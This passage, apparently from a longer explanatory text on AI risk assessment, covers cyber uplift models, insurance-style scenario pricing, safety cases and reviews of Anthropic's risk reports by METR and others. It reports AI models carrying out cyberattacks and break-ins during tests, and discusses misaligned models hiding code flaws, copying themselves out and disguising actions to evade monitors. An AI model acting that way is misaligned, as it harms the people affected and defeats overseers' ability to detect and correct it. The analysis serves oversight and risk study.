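The shares are calculated with logarithms, as in SaferAI's cyber models, because the quantities multiply. The logarithms of the four multipliers add up to the logarithm of the overall multiplier, 5.4, so the share for attempts is ln 2 / ln 5.4, or 41%. The dollar increases don't add up in this way. Changing each quantity alone would add $1 million, $2 million, $1 million and $0.4 million to the baseline, which is only half of the actual rise of $8.8 million.

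A bank deciding what to prevent should look at the last column instead. Holding each group to its old number of attempts would avoid $5.4 million of losses a year, half of the total.

The simulation can also give a higher average than the best guesses do. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, Murray and colleagues fit a curve with the mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. Suppose the most likely damage with AI is $1.2 million, but it could be as low as $0.4 million or as high as $5 million. The mean is then $1.7 million, and the expected loss is $15.3 million a year instead of $10.8 million.

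### What the nine cyber models found

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose most for phishing by amateurs. They were higher still when the modellers assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025, so the second set of results may now be more relevant. The models cannot represent a higher level of ability than this, because any stronger AI would get the same perfect scores on the benchmarks.

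No single quantity explained most of the increases. Attempts per attacker contributed most in the invented fraud, but not in any of the nine models. One reason the estimators gave was that attackers who make more attempts are more likely to get caught.

In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of October 2025 than in the baseline. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. One is a real effect, in which an unreliable tool might mislead a skilled attacker. The other is an effect of the estimates, which sometimes had a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline. In the fraud example, suppose an estimator keeps the most likely damage at $1.2 million but narrows the range from $0.4–5 million to $0.8–1.6 million. The mean drops from $1.7 million to $1.2 million, so the estimated risk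 falls by 29%.

Most of these estimates of how much language models help criminals came from a language model. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the uplift for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

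*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models in this way. The models were trained on a vast technical literature, have shown some calibration in forecasting, and are cheap enough to run that they can produce thousands of estimates and redo them as threats change. These advantages matter only if the models' forecasting ability carries over to risk estimates.

Murray and colleagues could compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts only for the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such gaps compound. Halving the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage reduces the estimated loss to one eighth. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than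 ten times as large as the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, although its instructions specified that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too.

The human estimates were an imperfect standard too. One expert gave a figure only a third as large as the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. In a separate test, the language model's estimates from two different benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

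Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions directly on their figures until further checks have validated them. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks. Even comparisons could mislead, though, because narrowing a range lowers the mean most where the baseline was most lopsided, and this could change how the scenarios rank.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

SaferAI's scenarios come mainly from past attacks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about events that nobody has listed. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An event leaves the third group when somebody describes it.

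In one proposal, a group writes a detailed scenario and gives it to a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how often the event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency then combines these figures with estimates for observed events, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and Zᵢ is the loss from the *i*th one, the total loss is

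X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Cumulative losses follow a compound Poisson process if catastrophes arrive independently at a constant average rate and their losses are independent draws from one distribution. With an average of λ catastrophes a year and an average loss of ξ per catastrophe, the expected loss is λξ a year. A catastrophe that happens on average once in 50 years and costs $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year, although about 98% of years have no loss.

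Carpenter and colleagues compare this approach with an analyst who relies on past events and notices each imagined risk only with some probability π. The analyst's estimate differs from theirs by

(π₁ − 1)λ₁ξ₁ + (π₂ − 1)λ₂ξ₂ + …

with one term for each imagined risk. If the $5 billion catastrophe is the only one, and the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing it, the estimate is too low by an average of $80 million a year.

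This result is less impressive than it looks, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own figures. If the catastrophe really happens once in 500 years, its expected loss is $10 million a year. An analyst who ignores it is then wrong by $10 million, while the underwriters are wrong by $90 million. For underwriters to have a smaller dollar error than someone who ignores a risk, their estimate must be less than twice the true figure.

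Carpenter and colleagues accept that imagined losses have no "reality check", so they add random errors to the model. Those errors average out to zero, but the experts who imagined the break-up of Canada erred in one direction, raising their probabilities until they added up to 158%.

### Why the writers should not set the odds

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to prevent this kind of inflation. A writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe plausible will find it hard to conclude that it will almost never happen. Underwriters who didn't help write the story can be more sceptical. Carpenter and colleagues admit that the safeguard fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. The exercise could then lead a regulator to block a technology because of an inflated estimate, a mistake that an analyst who had never speculated might have avoided.

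Separating scenario writers from underwriters may not be enough, even if the underwriters are calm. The forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1982 had not written the scenario about an invasion of Poland, but those who read it still gave a higher probability than those who judged the plainer event. An agency could test for this by giving some underwriters the full story and others a one-line description of the same event. If those who read the full story gave higher probabilities, the agency would know the details were inflating them.

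Insurers in the United States already do part of this work. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program requires them to respond to a "data call" in which they mainly estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack described in detail. An insurer can work out these losses from the buildings and workers it covers in the affected area, but it has no comparable information for estimating the likelihood of the attack. This precedent is therefore good evidence that underwriters can estimate ξ from an invented scenario, but very little evidence that they can estimate λ.

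Carpenter and colleagues expect speculation to help most in the early rounds, before outside analysts notice the same risks. They would continue only while another round is worth the effort. Publishing the scenarios may also help people prepare, but it could give attackers ideas, and an AI system working against its overseers might choose something the scenarios don't describe. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to correct the estimates.

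### What a scenario stands for

A probability for a detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027* or a story that names a street and an hour, is useful only if the scenario stands for a class of similar events and everyone estimating the probability has the same class in mind.

Each of SaferAI's scenarios covers a class of events, such as ransomware attacks on small firms. The expected number of attacks is estimated from the numbers of attackers and attempts. It is harder to generalize from one scenario to cybercrime as a whole. Murray and colleagues recommend working out how each scenario relates to the broader category it represents, then scaling the limit on acceptable risk to match.

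Suppose a regulator will tolerate $100 million a year in extra losses from AI-assisted fraud. If the invented fraud scenario accounts for 10% of the problem, its share of the limit is $10 million, so a rise of $8.8 million is acceptable. If it accounts for 5%, its share is $5 million and the same rise is too high. The decision depends on this percentage, which the fraud model does not estimate.

The problem is worse in *Dark Speculation*, which favours highly detailed narratives. The detail helps with estimating losses and finding a point where someone could intervene. But suppose writers produce ten narratives about a class of catastrophe that happens once in 100 years. If the underwriters give every narrative the rate for the whole class, adding the ten rates gives one catastrophe every ten years. If they give each narrative the rate for that exact event, say one in ten million years, averaging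 the rates makes the class seem 100,000 times rarer than it is. Carpenter and colleagues add the rounds in one formula and average them in another, so an agency using their method would first have to decide which rate the underwriters are estimating.

One solution is to estimate the probability of a whole class of scenarios directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, by any route. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. Over ten years, those rates imply chances of about 3% and 14%. This method avoids having to decide whether one scenario is typical, but it gives little guidance on which step in a scenario to block.

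SaferAI also objects that experts answering a broad question might picture quite different scenarios without realising it. In a reply to critics of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the method, one of the modellers says that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. The concern is fair, but Murray and colleagues also accept that narrow steps leave out routes that an expert answering the broad question might have considered. A panel could ask both the broad and the narrow questions and investigate any large gap between the answers.

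### Overlaps and omissions

The nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that they do. Some scenarios may overlap. One covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and its losses include ransomware attacks by the buyers, while two others cover ransomware directly. Anyone adding the totals would have to check that no attack was counted twice.

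Omissions are harder to notice. Engineers often add a "leak" term to a model, which is the probability that the harm happens by a route the model does not include. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity, so any missing route makes the estimated chance of success too low. The mechanics who worked from a shortened fault tree made a similar error, but SaferAI's is deliberate and easy to find.

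Choosing scenarios from past records also favours familiar attacks. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI might produce entirely new attacks, such as ones carried out by an AI agent. Murray and colleagues replied that these were probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Within eight months, Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. This shows that the omitted kind of attacker was already possible, but the attack did no known harm, so it does not prove the modellers wrong about losses.

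Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to avoid such gaps by starting from the AI system instead of a list of attacks. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask what could go wrong in each area and trace the routes both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Murray and colleagues think this is systematic but may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Assessors could combine the two methods, using the broad search to find hazards and the detailed models to measure the few that look largest.

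### Steps and quantities that move together

When attackers differ in skill, estimating each step's chance of success without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded can cause a large error. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each of two steps, while the other half have a 10% chance at each. Then 41% of attacks succeed, because nearly everyone who passes the first step is skilled and will probably pass the second. Multiplying the average success rates for the two steps, which are both 50%, would give only 25%.

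SaferAI reduces this problem by asking experts to assume success at the previous step. In the example, they should then give 82% for the second step, so the probability of passing both steps is 50% × 82% = 41%. With more than two steps, this works if nobody can pass a step without passing all the earlier ones. Real attackers don't always follow a fixed order, so the result is an approximation.

The four main quantities can also be correlated. If a fraud succeeds more often, more criminals will probably try it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be weak, with 20 groups and a 1% success rate, or strong, with 40 groups and a 5% rate. The averages are still 30 groups and 3%, but the expected loss is $13.2 million instead of $10.8 million. Drawing all the values in a simulation run from the same expert captures some of this correlation, because an expert who thinks AI is powerful will tend to give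 high values for both the number of groups and the success rate.

SaferAI could go further by using copulas, which are mathematical tools for linking uncertain quantities. In the same reply to critics of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modeller says this would mean asking experts for even more numbers, and that it is unclear whether the benefit would be worth the burden. That doubt seems reasonable when each expert already has to give 50 sets of answers. It would take less work to rerun the model with a few plausible links and see whether any decision changes.

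*Dark Speculation* has a similar weakness because it assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues point out that several attacks might follow the discovery of a single new technique. If the long-run rate is the same, this clustering doesn't change the average yearly loss, but it makes the worst years much worse, which matters a great deal to an insurer with limited reserves.

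Rare, enormous losses are another problem for both methods. SaferAI's experts give a range for the average damage, and few people can account for extreme cases when estimating an average. If one successful fraud in 1,000 cost $1 billion, the average damage per fraud would rise by about $1 million, and the expected loss would rise from $10.8 million to $19.8 million a year. With nine successful frauds a year, such a case would occur about once in 111 years, so it would probably be missing from the records the experts consult. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately.

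### Exact figures or broad bands

A figure like $10.8 million looks like a measurement even when it comes from four guesses. Murray and colleagues reply that exact numbers help experts find where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one expects 30 criminal groups and the other 300.

The history of nuclear power offers some support for this argument. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts that an adviser on the 1975 reactor safety study asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The US regulator rejected some of the study's findings four years later. But because the study had stated its assumptions, reviewers could criticise specific data and modelling choices. This benefit depends on publishing the assumptions with the result, and is lost when a headline quotes only the total.

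Wisakanto and colleagues instead use broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, because there is too little data on new and rare harms to justify exact probabilities. They estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI has the capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Assessors combine this likelihood with a severity band to place the risk on a ten-level scale, and they record their evidence and assumptions.

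Bands this wide suit the evidence, since estimates from SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten. But changes that matter can fall within a single band. Suppose one band runs from $1 million to $10 million and the next from $10 million to $100 million. The invented fraud moves up a band when its expected loss rises 5.4-fold, from $2 million to $10.8 million. The same rise from $1.1 million would take it to $5.9 million, which is still in the lower band.

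Broad bands don't remove the uncertainty that comes from multiplying, either. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere within a factor of ten, their product could fall anywhere within a factor of 1,000. An assessor who then places the risk in a single band makes a judgment nearly as exact as those of SaferAI's experts.

Another option is to keep the whole range of severities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts divided probability among several levels of harm over five years, with a detailed description of each level. An expert could therefore say that a risk would most likely do little damage but had a small chance of being catastrophic, which a single expected loss would not show.

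The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no consensus on what that is. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and people behind both SaferAI's method and the banded one helped write it.

Comparing forecasts with events would help settle the matter. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before uplift studies take place and check them afterwards. One of their models also predicts that certain criminal groups will each carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to detect an increase that large. It would still be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to AI, because AI and the attackers' methods are changing at the same time. If no increase appeared, there would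 be good reason to revise the model.

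## Safety cases and company risk reports

Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use takes more than an estimate of a harm. Companies that run oil platforms and nuclear plants often have to defend that decision in a structured argument called a safety case. Waymo uses the same kind of argument for its new software. Anthropic has published similar arguments about its AI models since 2025, and outsiders can now compare some of them with what happened later.

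### Claims, evidence and doubts

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that clones voices. Its top claim is that fraudsters will seldom manage to clone a stranger's voice with it. Three subclaims support this:

1. Fraudsters could misuse the program only through the app, through the version for software developers, or by stealing a copy.
2. A consent check, in which the owner of the voice reads out a random sentence, stops misuse through the app and the developer version.
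3. The company's security prevents theft.

Each subclaim needs evidence. For the consent check, the evidence might be that testers tried to fool it 300 times and failed every time. The company also has to explain why this supports the subclaim, for instance by arguing that real fraudsters would try much the same tricks.

A defeater is a doubt that would break the argument if it proved justified. Somebody might contradict the subclaim directly by cloning a stranger's voice. The evidence might be faulty because the testers left some successes out of their logs. Or the evidence might be accurate but fail to support the subclaim, because no tester thought of stitching the random sentence together from clips on social media. Even if the testers behaved exactly like fraudsters, 300 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 1%, by the rule of three.

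The safety case's first subclaim lists scenarios, and the company has to rule out each one. A reviewer can also use a scenario to challenge the argument, for example by going through the steps of the fraud against Sharon Brightwell and asking which ones the program would have prevented. Even an unlikely scenario is useful here if the argument doesn't cover it, because the company then has a gap to fix or a risk to estimate, perhaps with a quantitative risk model.

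### What three 95% subclaims are worth

If the top claim requires all three subclaims, the subclaims are independent, and the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the top claim should be 0.95³, or about 86%. With ten such subclaims, it would be about 60%.

Doubts about subclaims are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the company has badly underestimated how determined fraudsters are, and that this mistake would make all three subclaims false. If the remaining doubts are independent, there is a 91% chance that all three subclaims are true.

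| Relation between the doubts | All three subclaims true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| At most one subclaim can be false | 85% | 100% |
| Independent | 86% | 99.99% |
| 3% chance of a shared mistake | 91% | 97% |
| All true or all false together | 95% | 95% |

Shared doubts raise confidence in an argument that needs every subclaim to be true, but lower it when any one subclaim would be enough, as with three safeguards that could each stop an attack alone. If each safeguard fails in one attack in 20, all three fail in about one attack in 8,000 when their failures are independent, but in one in 20 when they always fail together.

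The 86% is confidence in the argument, so a risk estimate must also include what would happen if the argument were wrong. Suppose fraudsters would use the program ten times a year if all the subclaims are true and 1,000 times otherwise. The expected number of uses is then about 151 a year, fifteen times what the company would report if it assumed its argument was right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes the general point that when an argument leads to a very small probability, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is flawed.

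### The Nimrod

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a hot air duct.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had already prepared a safety case for the fleet. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that preparing it carefully would have exposed the danger. Instead, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed it over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

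The engineers had listed the duct as a hazard and thought of roughly the right scenario, but they treated a fuel leak there as improbable. Thirty years without losing an aircraft in this way was also weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. That record is compatible with an average rate of one such loss every ten years, and the refuelling equipment that contributed to the accident had arrived only in the 1980s.

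Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thought the method itself encouraged this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read ambiguous evidence favourably. She preferred to have them try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

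Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the criticism but think the method can be repaired. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask safety case authors to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and to record the ones they have answered so that a reviewer can see which doubts they considered. Defenders also want people outside the project to challenge the argument.

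The Nimrod also had an outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent scrutiny. Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do so. An independent adviser does little good without asking hard questions. Reviewers who start from the company's list of hazards will probably also overlook what is missing from it, as the mechanics did with the shortened fault tree. They could write their own list before reading the company's.

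There is very little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Leveson found no well-designed study that showed it, and defenders rely mainly on expert opinion and the history of particular industries. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and has had no comparable platform disaster since. But it also changed the regulator and required new emergency valves, so safety cases can't fully explain that record. Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a reform worked. An industry that averages one every ten years has a 37% chance of a decade without one even if nothing changes, and a 61% chance if a reform halves the risk.

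### Numbers for an AI safety case

Engineers have tried many ways of calculating confidence in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined twelve of them and found that each could give implausible answers.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument, which in this case held that an AI model is safe because it lacks the skill to help with cyberattacks. They had similar trouble putting a number on their confidence, although trying to do so helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had several language models estimate the probability of each basic claim, compare reasons and revise. Like SaferAI's simulated experts, such a panel can be consistent without being accurate.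 Their suggestion for ranking defeaters, or doubts about the argument, seems more immediately useful, because a company with a month to investigate doubts should begin with those that could change its decision.

### Threat scenarios in company frameworks

Most AI developers that publish anything about catastrophic risks publish a framework, which is a policy for identifying and limiting them. It usually begins with a few threat scenarios, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon. For each scenario, the company sets a threshold for the abilities required, tests its models for those abilities, and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses the threshold. The choice of scenarios therefore determines much of what the company measures.

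In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria taken from older industries. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and the policies often used words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. These scores measure whether a commitment is written down, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

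Leaving a scenario out of a risk report can have practical consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its February risk report, which had not considered possible risks from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Staff read 62 of the contractor conversations in full and found no clearly concerning misuse.

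Anthropic nevertheless went back and raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", explaining that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. That reasoning seems right. The gap apparently did little or no harm, so it is weak evidence about how often contractors misuse models, but it is good evidence about how well Anthropic knew its own systems.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

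A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or a reasonable person would object to. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its report on Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating for misalignment rose to "low" in August. Without numbers, readers can't tell how much the risk grew while it was still rated "very low", or whether only a small further increase moved it to "low".

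The August argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), concerns models that have access to an organisation's systems and could tamper with them. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help later models, copying itself to outside computers, or undermining a government's decisions. It then defends eight claims about these pathways. For each type of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the harm it would be expected to do, times the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic mostly describes these quantities in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

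Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to evade the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several other claims depend on it. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely because the company would probably have seen signs of it. That only follows if a misaligned model couldn't hide the signs.

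In his critique *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic accepts this dependence. He rejects Claim 6, that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread but unknown misalignment. He argues that people are unlikely to have limited the effects of misalignment they haven't detected. In terms of the table above, Anthropic's several safeguards could all fail for the same reason.

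An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. One of Anthropic's arguments is that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Suppose a plan takes 20 attempts, 80% of them happen where monitoring is in place, and the monitor recognises 20% of those. If the attempts are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is 3%. If there is also a 10% chance that the model can disguise its actions so well that the monitor never recognises them, the chance of missing all 20 rises to 13%, and extra attempts could not bring it below 10%.

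Mowshowitz also objects to Claim 7, that the list of threats is sufficient. A company that names eight threats and prepares for each has shown only that it can prepare for threats it has thought of. He would give the list more weight if the eight were a "held out test set", a machine learning term for examples the designers didn't use while building a system. Anthropic could try this by asking outsiders to think of a ninth threat and checking whether its existing safeguards would stop it.

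Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating. By his account, Anthropic's claims implied a "very low" risk from unintentional misalignment that follows one of the eight pathways, but Anthropic called it "low" because it had become less certain. He adds that the overall rating could not have been below "low" anyway, because Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. When it published the report, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attack during the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

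### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluator METR, read Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

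That last criticism affects how much readers should learn from the rating. Suppose a company's methods produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should become only 84% sure after seeing a "low" rating.

An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also needs renewing with every new model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She adds that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, so talk of auditing them is premature.

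Early in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the subclaims supporting that rating weak. It also gave some weight to the weeks in which people had used the model without a major incident.

A second review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concerned the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research. It found that Anthropic's February assessment relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had counted a missing answer as a no. The error made little difference to the result, because if 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no, up to 17% of the whole staff might still answer yes, and with 15 answers the limit is 18%. A larger problem is that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys, as METR had found in earlier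 research. METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed with it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

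METR agreed with Anthropic in all four of its verdicts. That count is misleading because METR drew partly on evidence from outside the reports, so its agreement supports Anthropic's ratings more than Anthropic's ability to arrive at them.

### An incident that nobody had noticed

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the fourth break-in that Anthropic found in its security tests. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic therefore did not know about the break-in when it published its February report, and METR could not have known about it when it was reassured by weeks without a major incident.

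The incident happened in a test, so METR's observation about ordinary use may still have been true. But a record without incidents is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an incident, and none of the four break-ins was discovered at the time. Mowshowitz used the first three to question Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if its models misbehaved.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's monitoring catches 95% of serious incidents or only 50%. After one missed incident, the probability of the lower figure rises to 91%. Four independent misses would make it almost certain, but a single configuration error caused all four of the actual misses, so it is safer to count them as little more than one. Anthropic might reply that its monitoring was never meant to cover the tests involved. That would defend its claim about how well the monitoring works but weaken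 its claim about how much it covers.

One example can change an overall judgment this much because it directly tests an assumption the judgment depended on. A single missed incident would matter far less if the detection rate had already been measured over a thousand trials. Anthropic's claims about detection rest partly on experience and judgment, so each new failure deserves considerable weight.

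### What outsiders could not read

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers know that the examples exist and that they suggest weaker monitoring, but can't judge how serious they are.

Leaving out examples can mislead readers even if every published example is accurate. Suppose monitoring caught 12 of 20 problems, or 60%, and the company publishes 10 of the 12 successes and 2 of the 8 failures. Readers see 10 successes in 12 examples and estimate a catch rate of 83%.

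If the company also says it withheld eight examples, readers can work out that the true rate is between 50% and 90%, depending on how many of the eight were successes. If an independent reviewer then reports that the withheld examples were worse on average than the published ones, the upper limit falls to 80%. Neither statement gives details of any particular example, so a company could allow both without revealing technical secrets.

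Redactions can make a report more flattering to a company even if the company doesn't intend this. Anthropic redacted parts of its Mythos Preview report because it expected publishing them to increase the risk of misuse, or because they were commercially sensitive and the public benefit didn't justify publishing them. Failures may be more likely to be redacted than successes, because an account of how a model evaded a monitor could help an attacker do the same, while a routine success is usually safer to publish.

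Readers also depend on the reviewer's freedom to criticise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The October review is some evidence against the strongest form of this view, because METR published severe criticism without redactions even though Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. But if a company has a veto, the public may see only the reviews that the company is willing to accept. The October review was also fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check the records behind it.

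METR had much more access for its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows outsiders which parts of the argument they are taking on trust, but doesn't let them check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

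## What regulators ask developers to write and to estimate

Anthropic largely decided for itself what its risk reports should cover and whether to use numbers. Regulators have begun to make some of those choices. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The British government writes and scores its own scenarios. California has passed a law that sets thresholds for large-scale harm, and it passed another law after a boy's death.

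### From a scenario to a decision

The EU's AI Act is vague about how developers of these models should assess risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail, and the European Commission accepts adherence to it as a way of showing compliance with the Act. The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet its obligations.

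Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help criminals attack a power grid. Under Measure 2.2 of the code, it writes scenarios in which this happens. Under Measure 3.3, it builds a risk model from those scenarios, tracing how the AI could lead to the harm. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the harm's probability and severity. Under Measure 4.1, it then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has already set and a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

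The first three steps produce Kaplan and Garrick's triplet of scenario, probability and damage. Signatories must take these steps for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public mental health.

The code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer, provided they are "appropriate". A developer could write one scenario about cyberattacks or fifty. The developer must also use "state-of-the-art" modelling, but specialists have not yet agreed on what that is.

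The code doesn't require developers to give numbers. They can give a range of percentages and euros, a score such as "moderate", or separate ratings such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. There is a case for using words when a developer has little more than guesses, because a regulator might trust an invented percentage too much. But words can hide large disagreements, as SaferAI's modellers argue.

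Verbal estimates such as "unlikely" also make it hard to follow another part of the code, which requires the safety margin to take account of uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a developer had given 20 independent risks a 5% chance each and four had materialised, it would have good reason to widen its margin, because with well-calibrated estimates, four or more would materialise less than 2% of the time. If it had only called each risk "unlikely", it could argue that four out of 20 was consistent with its estimates.

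### Tiers based on ability

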